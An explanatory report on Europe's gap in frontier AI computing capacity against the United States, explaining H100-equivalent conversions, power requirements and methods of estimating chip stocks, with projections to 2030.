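# Europe's Frontier AI Compute Gap: Counting Chips Against the United States and Projecting to 2030

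## What AI computing capacity is and why frontier models need so much of it

Europe began 2026 with about 123,000 H100-equivalents of working AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States, according to Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Counting every project they class as confirmed or likely, they project around 3.2 million for Europe and at least 19.4 million for the United States by 2030.

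An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak speed of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, and it gives chips of different makes and ages a common measure. Chips run below their peak speed in practice, so totals in H100e overstate the computing power actually achieved. Between 2026 and 2030, the American lead over Europe shrinks from about eleven to one to about six to one, while the absolute difference grows from 1.3 million H100e to more than 16 million. The 2026 figures cover operational stock, meaning chips that are installed and running. Most of the 2030 totals are still planned stock, which companies and governments have announced or are building.

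### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built to do thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. AI models need this because a model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of very large tables of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying those tables by other numbers that represent the user's text. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

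Engineers measure the speed of these chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on short, 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its H100-equivalents on this 8-bit speed. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that provides much of the public data on AI computing.

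The chips are expensive and hard to get. An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, and a current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, so European and American buyers compete for the output of the same factories. Leaders of most of the large AI companies have said that they want more chips than they can buy.

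Training a large model takes many chips. Manufacturers assemble packaged chips into devices called accelerators, put several in a server and mount the servers in racks, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips, and its newer racks join 72 through very fast direct connections. A cluster is a large set of such racks on one campus, usually linked closely enough for all the chips to work on one task. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

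### Training and inference

Developers use these machines for training, the computation that produces a model, and for inference, running the finished model to answer people's requests.

At each step of training, the software divides a batch of text among the chips. Each chip uses the model's current parameters to predict its share of the text, measures the error, and calculates how to change each parameter to reduce it. The chips then combine their corrections so that they all start the next step from the same updated model. A training run repeats this many thousands of times. Frontier models, the world's most capable models of their time, are also too big for a single chip's memory, so developers split each model across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results within every step.

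Inference demands less of the connections between chips. Each user's question is independent of the others, so separate servers can answer them, even in different countries. The model typically fits in one rack or less. A company can therefore spread its inference over many small sites, and scattered chips that would be of little use for a frontier training run can still serve millions of customers.

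Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and the other half to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also found that the final training runs, which produce the released models, took a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs take the smaller share because developers first try out many ideas at smaller scale. A developer with only enough chips for one frontier run would have none left for the experiments needed to design the run, or for serving customers afterwards.

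### Why a training run has needed one site

The exchange at the end of each step ties a training run to one place. In the usual form of training, chips work in lockstep, and none can begin the next step until the slowest results have arrived. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes steps that involve many millions of data transfers, any one of which can leave GPUs idle across the whole job if it comes late. Because the chips depend on one another, a single broken link often used to crash a run, and the developer then had to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

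Failures become a bigger problem as the number of chips grows, because more links mean more failures and each failure stalls more hardware. During training, OpenAI has seen several connections drop out and recover every minute. It worked with Microsoft, Nvidia and three other chip companies to develop a protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around a broken one within microseconds. The accompanying network design can connect about 131,000 GPUs with only two layers of switches. Smaller runs also lose time. Microsoft trained its MAI-Base-1 model on 8,192 Nvidia chips in one cluster at one site, and according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, the run made useful progress 90% of the time.

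Developers have put all the chips for a frontier training run in one place because chips exchange data far faster within a rack than between buildings. Links between cities are slower still, and the time signals take to cover the distance adds a delay that no equipment can remove. The site therefore needs enough electricity for all the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, one of Nvidia's GB200 chips accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding servers and network, so 100,000 of them need about 210 megawatts before cooling. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele name the shortage of power at any single site as one of Europe's main obstacles. Techniques for training one model at several sites have improved quickly since 2023 and may reduce the need to put all the chips in one place.

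### How much computation a run takes

Four numbers determine the size of a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Running 10,000 H100s for 100 days at 30% utilisation gives about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their combined peak speed is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵), and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is 2 × 10¹⁹ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes the same duration and utilisation for a much bigger hypothetical run.

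The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as this example. The 10,000 H100s would need almost three years for that, and 100,000 would need 100 days.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has probably taken the record from Grok 4. Developers seldom publish FLOP totals, and OpenAI gave none for Astra, but it said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive wrote in a post covered by The Next Web (2026) that the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell model. Epoch AI rates the GB200, the Grace Blackwell chip that OpenAI uses in its largest training clusters, at 2.53 H100e, so 100,000 of them equal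 about 250,000 H100e. If the run lasted 100 days at 30% utilisation, it took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, between two and three times Grok 4's total. OpenAI has confirmed neither assumption, but a run half as long would still exceed Grok 4's total. The run occupied about twice the capacity that RAND counted in all of Europe at the start of the year.

Since 2020, the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a plausible range of four to six, and is now some 10,000 times what it was. Epoch AI attributes the growth to using more chips in parallel, longer training runs and better chips. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and if the trend holds there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. At fivefold annual growth, a training run that matches the largest today would use a twenty-fifth of the computation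 of the largest run two years later.

Chips also become outdated for frontier training. According to Epoch AI, the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it has been 3.9 years, and the H100 is now older than that. Much of the hardware Europe had running at the start of 2026 may still be useful in 2030, but not for training frontier models.

This pace may not last. The combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, only half as fast as the training runs, and the leading developers cannot keep taking a larger share of the supply indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that they will reach that limit within a few years, after which their growth would fall back towards the industry's rate unless spending on chips rose enormously. Longer runs, which have supplied about a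 third of the growth since 2018, may also reach a limit, and Epoch AI thinks this could slow the trend after 2027. Slower growth at the frontier would make it easier for Europe to catch up, but would not by itself close the present gap.

A bigger training run does not always give a better model. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, its predecessor at OpenAI, because the company had found better returns in the later stages of training. Grok 4 learned from more data than any model before it, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improved methods. But developing better methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test them. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5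 once these experiments are included.

### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

Suppose an American cloud company builds a data centre in a European country, fills it with 20,000 AI chips, and rents half of them to a European start-up and half to an American AI developer. "Europe's compute" then includes all 20,000 chips if counted by location, none if counted by ownership, and 10,000 if counted by use. Readers cannot always tell which count a press report or policy paper uses.

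Counting chips by location, owner or user serves different purposes. Location determines which grid supplies the power, which authorities grant the permits and which country's courts have jurisdiction over the site. The owner collects the rent and chooses who can use the chips when contracts expire. For the question of who can train a frontier model, the count by user matters. A European developer can rent chips in Texas, so a shortage of chips in Europe does not by itself stop it from training a large model. But it would then depend on an American provider and American law, which is a large part of what worries European governments.

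Frontier AI developers commonly rent their computing capacity. Cloud companies own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers) held around 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Some developers rent from direct competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic while Google DeepMind builds rival models, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, with around 300,000 H100e, and part of the second. Such deals can transfer the use of a large amount of capacity while the chips stay in the same place and under the same owner.

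Epoch AI uses customs and production records to estimate which countries AI chips are in. It keeps separate datasets on which companies own the chips and, most recently, on how much computing capacity five leading developers use. Those five probably used less than half of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. The rest went to other work, such as choosing advertisements and posts on social media. A country's total capacity is therefore considerably larger than the capacity available there for frontier models.

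Estimates of compute by user also show how much totals depend on the counting method. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had access to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 (range 1.25 to 2.19 million). That median is higher than the 1.4 million that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, writing for RAND, give for the entire United States at almost the same date. The RAND figure can hardly be a full count, because OpenAI rents mainly from American companies and Epoch AI puts the world's running stock at 12 to 16 million H100e.

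## How chips are converted into H100-equivalents

Analysts convert a group of chips into H100-equivalents with one formula, in which the last number is the H100's peak 8-bit speed:

H100e = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

If a site has several kinds of chip, the analyst converts each kind separately and adds the results. Every chip has several peak speeds, because most chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. For some chips, the choice of speed doubles or halves the H100-equivalent count.

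The H100-equivalent has two common versions. Epoch AI's dataset of large clusters takes a system's highest speed in 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic and divides it by the H100's 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates how many chips the main designers have sold, divides a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. The two methods nearly always give the same result, because almost every AI chip is at least as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit or 32-bit.

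Both versions use "dense" speeds. Chip makers often advertise a higher "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Nvidia's brochure for the H100 gives a sparse speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the dense speed of 1,979 trillion. Dividing another chip's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed therefore makes that chip look twice as fast as it is.

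### Converting individual chips

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares the choice of length to writing a sum of money to the last cent or rounding it to the nearest billion. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take less memory to store and less work to multiply. Developers trained models mostly with 32-bit numbers until the late 2010s, then moved to 16-bit and have since moved partly to 8-bit. Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed for its sales data because it understands that the major AI companies now use 8-bit numbers widely for both training and inference.

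For most chips, the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit makes no difference to the conversion, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed of both the chip and the H100. The table uses the dense speeds that chip designers publish, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Designer | 8-bit speed | 16-bit speed | H100e at 8-bit | H100e at 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
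| A100 | Nvidia | 624 | 312 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MI250X | AMD | 383 | 383 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 989 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 1,504 | 752 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 4,500 | 2,250 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 4,614 | 2,307 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 0.32, so about three A100s equal one H100e. The B200 performs 4,500 trillion, which makes it 2.27 H100e. Nvidia sells most chips of that generation in racks of 72 under the name GB200, and Epoch AI rates those chips about 10% faster, at 5,000 trillion operations a second. This gives the 2.53 H100e per GB200 used in the estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training run.

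Google's TPUv7, which it designs only for its own data centres and cloud customers, is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, almost level with the B200. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped around 800,000 TPUs of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their combined capacity at 2 million H100e, or 2.5 each. This average is higher than the TPUv7's figure because Google has begun to move to a faster generation. Huawei's 910C, China's best-known AI chip, joins two processors in one package but is equivalent to only about three quarters of an H100.

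Colossus, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, shows how to handle a mixed cluster. Pilz and colleagues think that it probably had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in March 2025. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so it also counts as one. Elon Musk said that July that the site was also running 30,000 GB200s. The total is:

- 150,000 H100s × 1 = 150,000 H100e
- 50,000 H200s × 1 = 50,000 H100e
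- 30,000 GB200s × 2.53 = 75,900 H100e

The 230,000 chips total about 276,000 H100e, a little under the roughly 300,000 that Anthropic agreed to rent there in 2026. The GB200s were 13% of the chips but more than a quarter of the capacity, so press reports of the number of chips at a site can mislead readers if they don't include the model.

### When the number format changes the answer

AMD's MI250X is the exception in the table, because it runs no faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. The US government's Frontier supercomputer has 37,632 of them, with a combined peak of 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in either format. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 7,283 H100e, the value in Epoch AI's dataset, while dividing by its 16-bit speed gives about 14,600.

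Both counts are valid, depending on the number format a developer uses. On paper, the Frontier supercomputer is equivalent to 14,600 H100s for training in 16-bit, but to only half as many for training in 8-bit. Pilz and colleagues based their growth trends on 16-bit speeds because developers did not widely train in 8-bit in the early 2020s, so 8-bit speeds would have overstated the practical performance of machines from that time.

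Europe has a machine of the same type in LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. Its 11,912 MI250X chips equal about 2,300 H100e at 8-bit and 4,600 at 16-bit. The difference is less than 2% of the 123,000 H100e that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele count in Europe, so changing the format would barely affect the European total.

Mixing number formats within one calculation causes larger errors. Pilz and colleagues give Colossus a speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025, measured in 16-bit. Dividing that by the H100's familiar 8-bit speed gives about 101,000 H100e, although the site had 200,000 chips of H100 speed. The mistake is easy to make because some official announcements give a speed in "exaflops" without stating the format. Pilz and colleagues often found the format missing for Chinese systems.

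Advertised 4-bit speeds cause the opposite mistake. Nvidia quotes 144 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic for a server with eight B300s, the successor to the B200, according to *NVIDIA HGX B300 GPUs win the long context inference*, an article by FPT, a Vietnamese technology company that rents out these servers. That is 18 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which looks like nine H100e, but the B300 is worth about 2.3 H100e at 8-bit.

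A supercomputer's place in the Top500, the traditional ranking, is also an unreliable guide to its H100-equivalents (H100e). The Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers do not. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, which has no AI chips, scored similarly on that test, at 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In 8-bit arithmetic, Eagle's peak is 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and Fugaku's is 4.3 × 10¹⁸, or roughly 14,700 H100e against 2,200.

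### From H100e to megawatts

Electricity companies, planners and many developers describe data centres by their power supply. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) contains a formula for the step from chips to power:

site power = power per chip × number of chips × 1.82 × building overhead

The power per chip is the most that the manufacturer expects the chip to draw continuously. The factor of 1.82 covers other equipment in the servers and network, such as ordinary processors, switches and storage. It comes from the specifications of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server. The building overhead is the whole site's electricity use divided by that of the computing equipment. Cooling accounts for much of the difference. American AI data centres had an average overhead of 1.14 in 2023.

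An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone. Multiplying by 1.82 gives 127 MW for all the computing equipment, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 145 MW for the site. Each H100 therefore takes about 1.45 kilowatts of site power, and a megawatt supports about 690 of them.

For Frontier, whose MI250X chips draw 500 watts each, the formula gives 40.1 MW with the 2022 overhead of 1.17, against a reported 40 MW. Pilz and colleagues used an earlier version of the formula to compare calculated and reported power for all the systems where they had both, and found a correlation of 0.97. That version had a factor of 2.03 instead of 1.82, which would put the 100,000 H100s at 162 MW. An error of about 10% in any single conversion is therefore quite possible. The formula gives peak power, and a site's average consumption is usually well below that.

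Some published gigawatt totals cover only the chips. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100e, which needed over 10 gigawatts (GW). That power figure is the sum of the chips' power ratings, and Epoch AI notes that whole data centres draw roughly twice as much. Dividing the two totals gives about 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt, but a one-gigawatt campus full of GB200s would hold only about a million.

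### Why a gigawatt buys more each year

Newer chips draw more power than older ones, but their speed has risen faster. The results below come from applying Epoch AI's formula to a one-gigawatt site for three generations of Nvidia chips, with the same overhead of 1.14 for each.

| Chip | Power per chip | Site power per chip | Chips per GW | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 0.83 kW | 1,200,000 | 380,000 |
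| H100 | 700 W | 1.45 kW | 690,000 | 690,000 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 2.49 kW | 400,000 | 1,010,000 |

A gigawatt of GB200s has a third as many chips as a gigawatt of A100s but more than two and a half times the computing capacity. Capacity per gigawatt also varies between chip designers. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI. That is around 640,000 H100e per gigawatt, slightly less than a site full of H100s would have, because the campus uses Amazon's own Trainium 2 chips.

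Pilz and colleagues found that the speed per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely through better chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows OpenAI's data-centre power tripling in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grows about fourfold a year. Its computing power per watt therefore rises by about a third a year, which is consistent with Pilz and colleagues' rate. For planned clusters whose chips do not exist yet, Epoch AI assumes a slower improvement of 1.26-fold a year.

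Over four years, these rates compound to a factor of 2.5 to 3.2. If a gigawatt of new chips provides one million H100e in 2026, a gigawatt of new chips in 2030 would provide 2.5 to 3.2 million. Governments and companies usually announce future sites in gigawatts, so converting them to H100e requires guessing which chips will be installed, and that guess alone can change the total by a quarter.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e. Both shares count chips by owner, and they imply that Chinese-owned chips do about 40% as much calculation per watt as everyone else's. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei's need more electricity for the same work. Gigawatts measure how much power a country devotes to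 AI, but they make China's share of computing capacity look more than twice as large as it is in H100e.

Europe 2031 uses gigawatts instead of H100-equivalents, reasoning that American and European data centres run on the same hardware, so the ratio between the two regions is the same in either unit. That holds as long as the chips in both regions are about equally new. If Europe kept its A100s running while American companies replaced theirs with GB200s, a comparison in gigawatts would overstate Europe's compute relative to America's.

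### What peak speed leaves out

H100-equivalents take no account of utilisation, which differs greatly between kinds of chip and kinds of work.

Memory speed matters most for inference. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. This often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, which the company weakened so that it could sell it in China, has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed and counts as about 0.15 H100e. Yet Pilz and colleagues report that it matches the H100 on some inference work because it reads its memory so quickly. Pilz and colleagues recommend using FLOP/s to judge how well a system can train models and memory speed to judge how well it can run inference.

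Epoch AI's 2023 analysis *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the speed of AI chips doubled about every 2.3 years, while the size and speed of their memory took around four years to double. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. As it grows, each additional H100e adds less inference capacity.

Chips exchange results at every training step, so two clusters with equal H100e can perform very differently if one has slower links. Pilz and colleagues still include clusters with weak networks in their data because an owner can usually replace the network for 10% to 20% of the whole system's cost. A weak network inside a European site is therefore much cheaper to fix than a shortage of chips.

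AMD's MI300X has a higher peak speed than the H100, but the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis tested both in 2024 and judged the MI300X less useful for large-scale training because its software was less mature. Huawei's chips may fall short of their rated speed for the same reason, so 0.76 H100e is probably a generous value for the 910C.

Owners can also get more from the same chips by dividing the work among them differently. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an Nvidia design that assigns the part of inference that depends on memory to one group of chips and the part that depends on calculation to another. Each chip then spends less time idle, but the total in H100e stays the same.

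Even a single system's output varies greatly with how its owner runs it. In November 2026, MLCommons, an industry body that organises standard tests, published results for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second with 1,536 requests at once, or 32 for each user. With five requests, the same type of system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. Total output was sixty times higher in the first case, but a company that promises its customers quick answers cannot run its chips near that level.

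Age lowers the value of a chip in ways that the conversion does not capture. An A100 can handle 8-bit whole numbers but not the 8-bit decimal numbers that developers use in training, so it has to train in 16-bit, at 312 trillion operations a second. An H100 can train in 8-bit at 1,979 trillion. For a developer who trains in 8-bit, the A100 is worth 0.16 of an H100, half its value in the table. Old chips also fail, and owners switch them off. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its sales totals, reasoning that the stock grows so fast that the oldest chips make up little of it.

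### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate measure for inference, the Inference Performance Index. It rates chips on their speed, their memory and the links between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Its reference chip is Nvidia's GB300, the rack version of the B300, instead of the H100.

The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. An agent is a model that works through a long task, such as repairing software, in many steps, and at each step it has to take account of everything it has read and done so far. In Epoch AI's standard case, each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier material already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Most of the work is then fetching stored results, so chips with large, fast memory and quick connections perform far better than expected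 from their FLOP/s alone.

On this measure, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, though its 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times as high. The chip's other specifications explain much of the difference. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 for an H200. It also reads memory 1.67 times as fast, exchanges data with neighbouring chips twice as fast, and can use 4-bit numbers efficiently, which the H200 cannot.

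Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all AI chips sold. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Uncertainty in the sales estimates gives a range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6 figure, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, provided about 73% of the inference capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak speed. An H100e of Blackwell chips therefore had about 2.7 times the agentic inference capacity of an H100e of other chips.

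The index is calculated from hardware specifications and does not account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. Nvidia, however, reports that a rack of GB300s can serve up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as H200s, whereas the index implies about four times, after allowing for the GB300 drawing twice the power of an H200. Nvidia's figure comes from one model under one set of speed requirements, with an average request of about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the length Epoch AI assumes. Nvidia also has an interest in choosing the most favourable case.

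Growth on the index will probably slow. The improvement from Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, to Blackwell was unusually large, and Epoch AI expects the next step, from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200, to multiply inference capacity per chip by about 2.2. Companies' chip purchases in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as their purchases a year earlier, while the capacity of the whole stock grew faster.

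### Comparing Europe with the United States

Epoch AI warns in the notes to its cluster dataset that "H100 equivalents isn't a well defined measurement" and advises readers to treat it as a rough guide. Epoch thinks the unit works fairly well for comparing machines built since about 2021, and less well for older ones.

Most chips in Europe and the United States are recent, and both regions buy mainly from Nvidia. If an H100 in Finland achieves 30% of its peak speed in training, an H100 in Texas with a similar network should achieve much the same, so the error cancels out when one total is divided by the other. The gap is also very large compared with the known distortions. The conversion would have to undervalue European chips by more than half relative to American ones to reduce the American lead in the RAND count from eleven to one to five to one, and nothing about the hardware suggests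 that it does.

The H100e totals are more likely to understate Europe's gap in inference than to overstate it, because American companies have been buying new chips in far larger numbers. Each H100e of GB300s counts for about 3.2 times as much on the inference index as an H100e of H200s. Suppose, hypothetically, that GB300s provided half of Europe's H100e and three quarters of the United States', with H200s providing the rest. The American lead in agentic inference would then be about fourteen to one instead of eleven to one.

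H100-equivalents (H100e) are a poor guide to what an individual site can do, because that depends on the site's network and on whether a single user can have access to all the chips at once. Pledges that give only a number of chips also can't be converted to a single H100e figure, because the result depends on the chip model. The European Union, for example, plans to support "AI Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. A site with 100,000 H100s would have 100,000 H100e and need about 145 MW, while one with 100,000 GB200s would have 253,000 H100e and need about 250 MW.

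## How today's European and American stocks are counted

No authority keeps a register of AI chips, so every total for Europe or the United States is an estimate. Analysts make these estimates by listing the clusters that owners have disclosed, dividing up the chips that manufacturers have sold, tracing chips through customs records, or adding up the electrical capacity of data centres. For about the start of 2026, estimates range from 1.4 million to around 14 million H100e for the United States and from 123,000 to around 1 million for Europe, but the ratio between the two regions varies far less.

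### Lists of known clusters

Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters began as the dataset for Pilz and colleagues' study. The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", used a language model to pick out the clusters mentioned in the articles they found, and added machines from the Top500 ranking and chip rental marketplaces. They then looked up each candidate's chips, owner, location and opening date by hand. Epoch AI includes a cluster if it is on one campus and had at least 1% of the speed of the largest known cluster when it opened. For clusters that opened after 2024, the minimum is 1,000 H100e.

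According to Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the performance on the list in March 2025 and China had 15%, which left 10% for the rest of the world, including Europe. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) totals Epoch AI's entries by region. By July 2025, clusters in the United States had a combined speed of 1,401 quintillion 16-bit operations a second, and those in the EU had 84.5 quintillion. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 1.42 million H100e for the United States and 85,000 for the EU, a ratio of 17:1. This breakdown counts the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland under "rest of world", so a total for the whole of Europe would be higher.

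The same series puts the American lead over the EU at about 5:1 in January 2023, 10:1 in January 2024 and 16:1 in January 2025, so the ratio can vary a good deal by date even within one list. The EU total also moves in jumps, because the list has so few large European sites that one or two openings can change the sum. It stayed flat from January to May 2025, then rose by 44% in June.

The list's main weakness is its coverage, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 20% of the world's cluster capacity in early 2025. Coverage is 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple. The list includes between a fifth and a third of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google mostly uses itself and seldom discusses. Coverage is best for the most prominent machines, and in March 2025 the list included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training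 runs.

Low coverage would not distort the ratio if the list missed the same proportion of chips in Europe and the United States, but nobody has measured coverage for Europe separately. Europe's publicly funded machines should be easy to find because public supercomputers publish their specifications, but the regional data centres of American cloud companies are much harder. If the list captured 20% of the EU's chips and 10% of America's, the true ratio would be about 33:1. With the percentages reversed, it would be about 8:1.

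The 11:1 ratio from Andersson Lipcsey and Negele is lower. The summary RAND published with their report omits the sources of their counts, the rules for including a site and the countries counted as Europe. Their American figure of 1.4 million H100e is almost the same as the Federal Reserve's sum for July 2025, which suggests it came from Epoch AI's list or one much like it. If so, the American total was already some months old at the start of 2026, and 11:1 is probably too low. Their European total is about 37,000 H100e above the Federal Reserve's figure for the EU. Sites in the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland could account for the difference, as could sites that opened in the second half of 2025.

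Cluster lists also include planned sites, which Epoch AI labels, and some readers mistakenly count them as existing capacity. *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, credits ten countries with 79 million H100e, including 39.7 million in the United States, and attributes the numbers to Epoch AI's data. That total is about five times the roughly 15 million H100e that manufacturers had sold worldwide. The American number is close to the 41 million H100e in the Federal Reserve's series when it includes every American site planned up to 2030, so the article almost certainly counts planned capacity as running.

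### Chip sales allocated to owners

A count of sales starts with the manufacturers, so it includes chips at undisclosed sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates drawn from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and press coverage. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales mainly from the company's revenue and the average price of its chips.

Epoch AI then divides the chips among their buyers. Nvidia tells investors that large cloud companies account for around half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not publish a figure for each one, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates. These put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was roughly 21%. Epoch AI checks such shares against each company's capital spending. In 2025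 it raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was building AI data centres faster than ever.

Figures for a single company can differ widely. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's AI chips that year, while the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000. Epoch AI runs its model many times with different plausible values and publishes a range with each median. It credits Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them, so it doesn't need to divide them among buyers.

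The American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese customers held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The remaining 24% or so includes the chips of SpaceXAI; CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI; Nebius, based in Amsterdam; and Nscale, based in London.

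European companies therefore own part of that 24%, but Epoch AI gives no figure for their share. The ownership data also does not show how many chips are in Europe. Epoch AI notes that American hyperscalers commonly build data centres abroad, and that the dataset does not cover which countries the chips are in.

### Customs records

Customs data can supply the locations missing from sales data. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the processor to its memory, so most of the chips leave the island as exports recorded by customs. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese press, explains that Epoch AI bases its method on these exports. Epoch AI adds data on domestic production, which matters mainly for China.

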